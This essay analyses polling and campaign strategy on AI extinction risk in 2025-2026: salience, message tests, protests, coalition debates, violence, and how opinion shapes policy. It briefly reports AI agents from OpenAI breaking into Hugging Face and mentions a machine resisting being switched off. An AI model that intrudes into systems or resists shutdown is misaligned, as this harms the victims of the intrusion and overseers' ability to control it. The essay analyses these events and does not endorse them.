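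In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They described concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60% in various polls. They noted that some polls showed concern about AI's harms declining, and found no strong evidence that fear of existential risk was growing.

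The best evidence on whether worry is growing comes from pollsters who repeat the same question. In both March and September 2026, slightly more than half of Quinnipiac University's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That rise could be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, which makes the margin on the change about 4 points. General worry about AI has probably grown, though slowly. In Fox News polls, the share of people extremely or very worried rose by 7 points over two years, to 63% in December 2025.

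### Believing in extinction without making it a priority

The Argument's poll is especially useful because it measured belief and priority in the same people. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain adds that 25% of all voters held the first view without the second, and this is enough to work out the rest:

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
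|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |

Voters who told a pollster that AI would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a top issue. About 7% of them did (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of the others (4 out of 73). The figures are rounded, so even this small gap may not be real.

This counts against the third premise of the argument for public awareness, which says that belief becomes a priority. Many of the 27% may not have fully meant their answer, since ticking "likely" on a survey commits them to nothing. Or they may have meant it but seen nothing that a politician could do. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver worried about losing his job to AI, who brought up the *Terminator* films and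 then said "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Campaigners would need a different remedy in each case, because a more convincing argument would not help someone who was already convinced but felt powerless.

Salience depends on wording at least as much as concern does:

| Poll | What counts as caring about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BPC Action, 30 June–1 July 2026 | The one top priority for Congress | AI not on the list |
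| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | One of the two top issues | 6% |
| Navigator Research, 1–5 October 2026 | One of five issues for the president and Congress | 21% |
| AP-NORC, before the November 2026 midterms | New AI laws as a high priority for Congress | about 40% |
| Pew, published 8 October 2026 | Very important to my vote | 44% |
| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | AI regulation is extremely or very urgent | 77% |

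The 77% from Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) shows only that people consider regulation urgent when asked about it. BPC Action's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026) could not have detected a voter who cared only about AI. Even the two rankings are not directly comparable, because the chance of choosing AI depends on how many issues a respondent can pick. Someone picking at random from a list of 20 issues would include AI 10% of the time with two picks and 25% of the time with five.

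Rating questions can overstate how much an issue matters to people, because respondents can call every issue important. Dana, the worried nurse, could honestly call AI very important to her vote and still choose a candidate based on hospital staffing. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) placed AI eleventh of 16 issues, and 84% of respondents called the economy very important to their vote. Similarly, about 8 in 10 voters in the AP-NORC poll wanted Congress to put the cost of living among its highest priorities, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

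Fear is no better as a measure. In Chapman University's annual survey in April, slightly more Americans said they feared AI harming the political process (51.9%) than a loved one becoming seriously ill (51.8%). Probably few of them spent more time that month worrying about AI's effect on politics than about a loved one's health. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek account of the survey, reports that AI had entered the top ten fears for the first time. But this was also the first year the researchers asked specifically about AI.

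Age provides another sign that worry and demand can come apart. Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 about the speed of AI development in the AP-NORC poll, but in May they were less likely than pensioners to tell Fox News that regulation was urgent, by 69% to 84%. (In Russia it was the old who worried more. Fears of losing control seemed justified to 68% of people over 60 and 49% of those under 30.)

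### From 7% to 21%

Navigator Research has asked the same ranking question several times, so its polls best show how much AI matters to Americans over time. In December 2025, 7% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, the largest rise of any issue in its polls that year. If each sample had about 1,000 people, two polls would rarely differ by more than about 3 points by chance, so the rise is almost certainly real.

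This is more favourable to the third premise than The Argument's poll, which came before most of the rise. By October AI was level with crime and taxes, though 61% of people named inflation and living costs, 44% named the economy and 41% named healthcare. Political professionals may not have expected the rise. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April only 6% of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues.

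But people who name AI as a priority may be thinking of their jobs, their electricity bills or their children's homework rather than extinction. When Navigator Research asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, but that option combined threats to humanity with cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons. The share of Americans who consider existential risk itself a political priority must be smaller than 21%, but no published poll shows how much smaller.

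In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Voters who care about AI but trust neither party can't easily use the issue to choose between candidates unless one party takes a clear position and convinces them it is sincere.

*美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes a Hart Research survey of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states, conducted between 26 October and 3 November. In the survey, 91% wanted the party's next presidential candidate to have a plan for AI, and 83% wanted the candidate to refuse money from AI companies. The first result is weak evidence of concern, since hardly anyone would want a candidate without a plan. The second is more informative because refusing money is a sacrifice, though the candidate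 would make it, not the voters.

### What moved opinion in 2026

Navigator's figure rose 14 points, 4 of them in the eight months to August and 10 in the next two months. This timing counts against explanations whose proposed cause came after the rise or long before it.

Books and campaigns fit the timing worst. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, and three months later AI was a priority for only 7% of Americans. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. The book may still have had a delayed effect that a national poll would not detect, such as making journalists more willing to believe the insiders who spoke up later.

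The agents' break-in at Hugging Face became public in July, but most participants in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of it. It probably affected voters later, through people in the industry who cited it as a reason for alarm.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September over fears that AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, echoed him and put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, and Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace. It was unusual for researchers and executives to warn the public about their own industry's products. The Straits Times reported that 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Most people must have got it from news reports rather than from the essay, since Navigator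 Research found that 83% of Americans were still unfamiliar with Amodei in early October.

The September warnings are therefore the best single explanation for the late rise in salience. But Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, OpenAI's second pause, President Trump's summit with technology companies and the last weeks of the midterm campaign all fell between mid-September and the October poll, or just before it. Monthly polls can't separate the effects of these events, or show whether one resignation would have mattered without the break-in that made it believable.

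Opinion about data centres has changed a lot, but the change may not be about existential risk. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that opposition to a local data centre rose from 32% in December to 58% in September. Much of this shift came before the warnings. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) shows that support dropped sharply between January and July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, published in August, reports opposition at 61%, up 12 points since February and March.

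Pollsters disagree about what this opposition means. Annenberg found that Americans' broader views of AI had stayed stable while their opposition to data centres grew, which suggests that people object to data centres for reasons specific to the buildings. The most common complaints in Boudreau's report were about energy costs (44%) and water (38%). But Seb Wride of Public First says in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) that the trend reflects growing concern about AI in general, and that data centres have become the focus of an "otherwise intangible argument" about how fast to move. Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026) supports his view, reporting that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, so most aren't reacting to noise or construction nearby. Henson (2026), in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers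 Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*, also thinks mixed feelings about AI probably contribute to the opposition in Texas.

Annenberg's evidence is stronger, because it compared the same attitudes at two points in time. If growing fear of AI had caused the opposition, Annenberg should have found that this fear had grown. Distance from a data centre does not prove much either way, since people who live far from one still pay electricity bills. Comparing countries would help settle the question. Public First describes the opposition as currently uniquely American, while the September warnings made news in many countries. If AI also rose as a priority in Britain or Germany that autumn, data centres could not be the main reason.

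AI's net favourability in Navigator's polls (the favourable share minus the unfavourable) fell from +8 in December to −9 in September, then recovered to +1 by early October. Among Republicans it had risen 16 points in a month, shortly after a summit at which Trump argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. More people called AI a priority in October than in September even though fewer disliked it, so some of those who had begun to call it a priority may want Congress to promote the technology. They are probably a minority, since 66% of Americans in the same poll wanted more regulation of AI and only 12% wanted less.

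## Whether to warn of extinction or of nearer harms

By October 2026, about a fifth of Americans counted AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address. But a priority has no effect until people act on it, for instance by signing petitions, marching, donating or changing their vote. Campaigners disagree about which warning will persuade people to act. Some talk about extinction because it is the danger they actually fear. Others would start with job losses, children's use of chatbots or local data centres, and hope that rules against those harms will also reduce the risk of extinction.

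### Why extinction might not move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues, makes the fullest case for warning of nearer harms. It gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction don't get people to act.

People avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people hold more tightly to their existing beliefs and look for reasons to dismiss the reminder. A book title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore get people's attention at first but not keep it.

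People also underestimate exponential growth. If some ability of AI systems doubled every four months, it would be 8 times greater after one year and 512 times greater after three. Someone who expected each year to add as much as the first would guess 22 times instead of 512, and a forecast of superintelligence within a few years would sound absurd to them.

People engage less with information they can't connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through a machine takeover, and most people know the idea from films, which make it easy to picture but hard to take seriously.

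Psychologists have documented all three tendencies, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI. In Roniger's experiment, frightening messages about extinction raised support for a pause, which counts against the idea that people simply shut out talk of death. People in the AI safety field also heard that they might die and acted on it, though Trippenbach and colleagues think those people are unusual.

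Nuclear war is a harder case for them, since warnings about it did mobilise the public. They reply that people in 1983 could watch *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack, with Hiroshima in mind, and that many remembered bombed cities from their childhoods. This is a good answer, but it implies that warnings about AI could start working once people have seen AI do something frightening.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. This is weak evidence that few people fear extinction, since someone who does might never type those exact words. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 with news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The rise in searches for regulation suggests that a single concrete case made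 people look for a political remedy.

### What the message test measured

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They had written three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed 4 randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

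Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Unlike a rating scale, it forces people to choose.

The survey produced 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 message displays, so each message appeared about 3,540 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, and divide by its appearances. Suppose people chose a message as best 700 times and as worst 1,100 times. Its score would be:

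(700 − 1,100) / 3,540 ≈ −0.11

If everyone picked at random, each message would be best about 885 times and worst about 885 times, and would score about zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24. The theme mattered more than the style of the message. But with only three messages per theme, one weak message could pull down a theme's average. This happened with mental health, which scored about zero without a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real.

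The ranking probably reflects what these people thought of these messages, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do, because the scores are only relative. One of the 18 messages would have come first and another last even if all of them would have persuaded everyone to sign a petition, or none would have persuaded anyone.

People are also poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. When the researchers tried the messages on 350,000 people, urgent and directive ones worked better. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore do best in the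 test and still lead few people to write to Congress.

The British trial by Social Change Lab comes closer to measuring action, because it included a real petition. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100 on its index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Extinction came last again, in a randomised trial in another country, which makes the result hard to dismiss. But job losses did much worse than in the American test, so campaigners can't assume that people will act on the harm they find most compelling.

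These figures are second-hand, and the essay isn't always reliable. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that people need a hero or victim to root for, which is not one of their three reasons. It also says concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60%.

Warnings about nearer harms can also fail to persuade. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly in the first round because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The more abstract claim that AI is dehumanising replaced it in the second round and did much better.

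A one-line message is also especially ill-suited to the extinction argument, because people already know what losing a job means but need a much longer explanation of why a machine might resist being switched off.

The American test is also old by the standards of this subject. It took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and eleven months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. If the extinction message scored badly because people had no concrete example to think of, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue, it should score better now.

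### A march of 300 and a petition of 1,800

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* supports its argument by comparing a protest with a petition. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

The first number is about right. PauseAI (2026) claimed that more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to Google's and Meta's on 28 February. *One year of PauseAI UK* gives a figure of around 300, and Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives the same figure for the protest's peak. Pull the Plug, one of the organisers, counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly. The petition is harder to check because the essay doesn't name the town.

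Even if both numbers are correct, the comparison is unfair, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a Saturday. It would be fairer to compare one petition with another, or to count the people who turned up at a planning meeting. The example is also selective, because the petition succeeded. The essay counts more than 800 community groups organising against data centres across the United States, and some of them have presumably lost.

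The two campaigns also asked for different things. The petitioners wanted to stop one building, which local officials had the power to refuse. The marchers wanted the heads of the world's leading AI companies to publicly endorse a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. People who worry about extinction might still have stayed at home because they thought the marchers' demand was hopeless. And the march was an alliance of different movements, so some of the 300 may have come for reasons other than extinction.

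The gap is still too large to explain away completely. Local groups oppose data centres in 49 states, but nothing comparable has formed around the risk of extinction.

The autumn brought evidence on the other side, in the form of a real action, volunteering. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reposted newspaper report from October 2026, says that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack. They reached 681, more than 13 times the level before the attack, in the week of Coxon's blunt warning that superintelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

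A few hundred volunteers spread over PauseAI's 17 countries won't worry many politicians by themselves. But a movement needs organisers as well as signatures, and the messages that recruit organisers may differ from those that get people to sign a petition. These volunteers joined because a real attack and a resignation made the danger believable, rather than because of a campaign slogan, and campaigners can't arrange such events.

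### The case for saying it plainly

Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that people who fear extinction should say so. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the danger as obvious and serious.

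He describes a dinner at which he urged people worried about AI to speak frankly to an elected official. Their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, in a process that could begin within three years.

On the book's website, Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against leading with smaller harms:

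- Listeners notice when someone is arguing for something other than what they really care about, and then trust them less.
- It is probably unnecessary, since frank conversations with officials have gone better than talk of deepfakes.
- The remedies for smaller harms will not stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may not be time to bring people round slowly.

SB-1047, the vetoed Californian bill, shows how the first and third reasons can work together. Soares advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include strong rules. He describes the resulting bill as more or less a requirement for annual safety reports. He thinks this looked suspicious, because nobody who believed that everyone was about to die would ask for paperwork. In his view, politicians therefore saw the bill as an attempt by established companies to shut out competitors. One of the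 drafters, a friend of his, drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares admits that the veto is consistent with both accounts.

His better evidence comes from the book's endorsements. He recalls approaching only about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. For this group at least, those numbers largely answer the complaint that only the favorable responses were shown. The friend who worked on SB-1047 was impressed by the endorsements, but added that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

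Soares and Trippenbach may both be right, because they addressed different audiences. Soares met officials over dinner and sent a whole book to experts, while Trippenbach and colleagues showed single lines to members of the public. An official who already fears superintelligence may find talk of deepfakes evasive, but a nurse with only a few seconds to read may pay more attention to a line about her job than to one about extinction.

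The argument from honesty also applies to fewer people than it seems to, because it only counts against those who fear extinction and hide it. A campaigner who sincerely worries about both jobs and extinction can still mention jobs first. Soares doesn't object to working with people on issues where their interests overlap, as long as everyone knows what he thinks.

His third reason is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to a message. If a campaign wins age limits for chatbots, developers can go on building superintelligence as before.

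Several readers of *A case for courage* accepted its advice but wanted limits on it. One warned that people have learned to ignore anyone who says that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention. Soares agreed that arguing from tiny chances does damage, and thinks people who believe the danger is large should say so. Another reader objected to treating a claim as obvious when the listener finds it strange, because the listener may wonder if the speaker thinks they're an idiot. He recommended stating the worry plainly while saying which parts are contentious.

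Who delivers the warning may matter as much as its content. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* advises people to tell friends, relatives and colleagues candidly about their fears, because people learn from those they trust which views are reasonable. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s that found voters follow respected people in their own communities. So a blunt warning might succeed coming from a colleague even if the same words would fail in an advertisement.

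### Whether to build a broad coalition

Campaigners who accept that nearer harms attract more people still disagree about whether to work with those people. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that already have power. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, the campaigner who wants to make unsafe AI bad for business, agrees. His main concern is extinction, but he thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

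The climate movement is the usual model for combining the two warnings. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with uniting varied groups by tying immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to the long-term danger. Nobody had done this for AI by 2025. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab's director described people's grievances about AI as fragmented and "largely under the radar".

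Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He fears that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns would drop extinction risk. He also thinks that the measures that mobilise people, such as moratoriums on data centres, often make poor policy. In his view, the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could ruin both. McCoy calls this "anti-politics" and replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, so the groups that take part will decide what the law contains.

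A reader commented under *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* that extinction risk is massively overblown and that they would never join a movement devoted to it, but would gladly join one against the harms AI is doing now. A coalition addressing both concerns would gain this person, as McCoy hopes. But if it had to give up a demand in a negotiation, this person would vote to give up the one about extinction, as Leicht fears.

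Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign purely about extinction has a 5% chance of getting a law, and that any law it gets would restrain superintelligence. A broad coalition has a 40% chance of getting a law, but its other members may trade away the part about superintelligence. The coalition is more likely to restrain superintelligence only if that part survives more than 12.5% of the time, because 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.05. McCoy's argument is mostly about how likely the coalition is to get a law, while Leicht's is mostly about whether the part on superintelligence would survive.

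Whether that part survives depends a lot on which remedy the coalition asks for:

| Grievance | Possible remedy | Effect on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that harm children | Age limits | None |
| Chatbots that harm children | Independent tests before release | Some, if the tests also look for loss of control |
| Lost jobs | Retraining or compensation | None |
| A local data centre | Refusal of planning permission | Little, if the developer can build elsewhere |
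| Danger of extinction | An international ban | Large, if governments can enforce it |

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that outrage over chatbots and suicide could lead to independent testing, audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, and that governments could later use the same measures against larger dangers. They concede that campaigns could instead stop at age limits, which might satisfy the public without creating anything useful. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also argues that these measures could be reused, but calls this the least proven of its claims.

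A coalition could win its campaign without reducing existential risk. Suppose that Dana, the worried nurse, belongs to a union that campaigns against hospitals replacing nurses with AI and wins a law on minimum staffing. Dana has finally acted, and the law improves her life, but she then stops campaigning because she has what she wanted. To keep her involved, someone would have had to tell her before the victory that the law does nothing about the danger she heard about in that long interview.

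Bernie Sanders's record is some evidence against Leicht's fear, since he proposed a ban on superintelligence six months after his bill against data centres. But a senator can easily introduce two bills, and he would face a harder choice if he could pass only one of them.

A broad coalition also has to keep support across parties. In its August test, Engagious found that conservatives would grudgingly accept particular measures but distrusted the idea of "more regulation". Some liberals feared that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Campaigners could probably win over more of both groups by naming a specific rule and explaining who would check that companies follow it.

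Some organisations warn of both extinction and nearer harms. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, so combining the two may do less harm than critics assume. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety supported a campaign in which online video creators, with more than 300 million subscribers between them, asked followers to sign a call for a global slowdown. It also co-sponsored a songwriting contest about life with AI. The winning song was about what humanity loses when machines make the art, and the third-place song was about building something people can no longer control.

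### If the predicted disaster does not come

Campaigners could lose credibility by raising alarm. If superintelligence is possible but takes until 2045, Coxon's end-of-the-decade warning would look foolish by 2031, and politicians who had repeated it would be embarrassed. People might then stop listening just as the danger became real.

Even someone who estimates the risk correctly can lose credibility. Suppose a researcher says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036, and that is the true probability. There is a 90% chance that 2036 will arrive without a catastrophe and people will say she was wrong. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be no survivors to recognise that she was right. A successful campaign creates the same problem, because people can't easily tell a disaster that was prevented from one that was never going to happen.

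Campaigners are less likely to be discredited if they don't give dates. Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to predict when a takeover would happen, and their claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so a decade without a takeover would not by itself refute it. But sceptics can then call the claim untestable, and people can more easily put off acting on a danger that has no date.

Slow progress might also discredit the warnings less than this worry suggests. AI is likely to keep producing impressive and sometimes alarming results even if superintelligence is decades away, and people who saw AI agents break into a company in 2026 have some reason to respect the warnings. Warnings about nearer harms are no safer, because a forecast of mass unemployment by 2028 can turn out to be wrong in 2028, and anyone can check it against official statistics.

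### Violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

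The worry is that someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone might conclude that hurting one of them is justified. That conclusion doesn't follow, even if we set aside the ordinary moral objections. An attack on one executive would leave every other developer free to carry on and would give politicians a good reason to treat campaigners as a threat instead of listening to them.

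Careless language could still encourage an attack. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

Talking about nearer harms would not remove the danger of violence. After someone shot dead the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024, many young people treated the suspect as a folk hero, and their anger had nothing to do with extinction. Much of the applause for the attack on Altman's house came from outside the AI safety field, while people inside it quickly condemned the violence. If anger is also the emotion that gets people to sign petitions, as Social Change Lab found, then any campaign that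 works will probably attract some dangerously angry people.

Transformer argues that a well-organised movement makes violence less likely because it gives frustrated people something else to do. It notes that decades of climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect. The comparison is reassuring but imperfect, because few climate campaigners claim that a handful of named people will kill everyone within ten years.

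A campaign group's rules do not bind people who leave it. PauseAI does not allow civil disobedience or direct action. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) recounts that Guido Reichstadter met a fellow activist through PauseAI who shared his interest in those tactics, and that Reichstadter went on to help found a separate group, Stop AI. His best-known protest, a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, hurt only him, and the company did not respond.

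Pull the Plug does allow direct action. In autumn 2026 its members interrupted an industry dinner in London where a senior Nvidia executive was speaking. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, had never done anything like it. Formosa Deportiva reports that she joined after a summer of growing alarm about catastrophic risks, and that she wanted to show others they "don't have to feel powerless".

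## Whether public concern changes what governments do

The fourth premise of the argument for public awareness is that governments will act once enough people treat AI as a priority. The argument needs this premise because a government can restrain a developer and a march of 300 people can't. Political scientists have studied this link for decades. Most find that policy often follows opinion on prominent issues, but they disagree about whose opinion it follows.

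Public opinion can change policy in three ways. Voters can replace a politician with someone who agrees with them. A politician who fears being replaced can change position first, which James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson called rational anticipation in *Dynamic Representation* (1995). Officials can also change their own views, because they hear the same warnings as everyone else or take the public's view as a guide.

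Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, is a recent example of the second route. In 2025 he said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in 2026, as opposition to data centres grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new ones. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Fear of voters probably changed Abbott's position within months, but it took an outside group to discover that the policy had not fully changed.

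### How often policy follows opinion

The classic study is Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). They compared answers to questions that American pollsters had asked more than once between 1935 and 1979, and found 357 cases in which opinion had changed significantly. For each case, they checked what had happened to policy a year later.

| What policy did | Share of cases |
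|---|---|
| Moved the same way as opinion | 43% |
| Did not change | 33% |
| Moved the opposite way | 22% |
| Unclear | 2% |

When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as public opinion 66% of the time (43 out of 65). Chance alone would give 50%, so governments were responsive, but not reliably. When opinion shifted by 20 points or more and policy also changed, the two moved together about 90% of the time. Agreement was also higher on salient issues, which is encouraging for efforts to make AI salient.

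But Page and Shapiro measured the direction of a policy change, not its size. If the public came to want a ban on superintelligence and Congress only required developers to publish an annual report, they would have counted that as a success, even though campaigners who think only a ban would prevent extinction would consider it a failure. Their sample also leans towards issues already in the news, because pollsters rarely ask about anything else.

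A weak law can reduce the demand for a stronger one. In a 1995 article, Christopher Wlezien found that Americans' support for more spending on defence and other programmes tended to fall once spending rose, and he compared the public to a thermostat. If voters respond to AI laws in the same way, some will lose interest in further laws after the first one passes, whether or not it lowers the risk.

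### Whose opinion counts

Page and Martin Gilens reached a gloomier conclusion three decades later in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They checked whether the government adopted the policy changes proposed in 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 within four years. They also estimated support for each proposal among people on middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile, and worked out which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against it.

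Taken alone, the views of middle-income Americans predicted policy quite well, mostly because affluent Americans tended to agree with them. When Gilens and Page included both groups and interest groups in one statistical model, the coefficient was 0.76 for affluent Americans, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for middle-income Americans. (A coefficient of 1 would mean that proposals with the least support never passed and those with the most always did.) A proposal had an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent Americans supported it and a 45% chance when four in five did.

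Newspapers wrongly reported this as proof that America was an oligarchy. Omar Bashir, another political scientist, pointed out that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien went back to the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the middle and of the affluent disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time, or on about 98 questions to the middle's 87. Gilens replies that people who get what they want only because richer people also want it have no real influence. He is right, but a campaigner may not care why a law passes.

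The "affluent" in this study were well-paid professionals rather than billionaires, since the 90th percentile was a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. There is no obvious reason to expect them to be much less worried about superintelligence than anyone else. Interest groups are the larger obstacle to an AI law, although AI developers are divided and have backed opposing sides with their spending on the midterms.

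### When few people are watching

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business has more influence over policy when voters care less about the issue. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, under governments of both the left and the right, because hardly any voters cared about takeovers. Legislators relied on managers' expertise, reporters repeated managers' arguments, and committees full of business representatives wrote much of the detail. These advantages helped managers less on executive pay, because it made voters angry and politicians could gain by defying managers.

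American AI policy has followed this pattern at least once. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a very long budget bill, where it might have passed with little notice. State officials, child-safety groups and others objected loudly, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order, which did not require a vote, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

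Culpepper argues that business has less influence when an issue is salient, which is encouraging for awareness campaigns. But the argument also implies that campaigners keep their advantage only while people are paying attention. Somebody must still define "superintelligence", decide which tests count and choose the inspectors, and most of that work happens with few voters watching.

### Testing officials directly

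Studies of past policy can't easily show whether public opinion changes what officials believe, because officials and voters react to the same events. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by running an experiment. They asked 103 members of the British parliament, 406 British government employees and 420 American government employees to read about fictional crises and imagine being national security adviser. In one crisis, Iran kills about 4,700 troops from the participant's country with missiles and nerve agents. Some participants read that 81% of the public would support a nuclear response, while others read that 81% would oppose it.

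The share who were likely to advise using nuclear weapons against Iran was much higher when the public was in favour:

| Participants | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The result for parliamentarians just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), probably because there were so few of them. Three earlier experiments found effects of similar size on other military questions, including a 16-point effect among members of the Israeli parliament.

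In a second crisis, North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Public support changed what participants would advise by only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was statistically clear only among the British government employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that strategic demands may outweigh public opinion once another country has broken the nuclear taboo. An official who believes a rival country is about to build superintelligence might likewise think they cannot let voters' wishes affect their decision.

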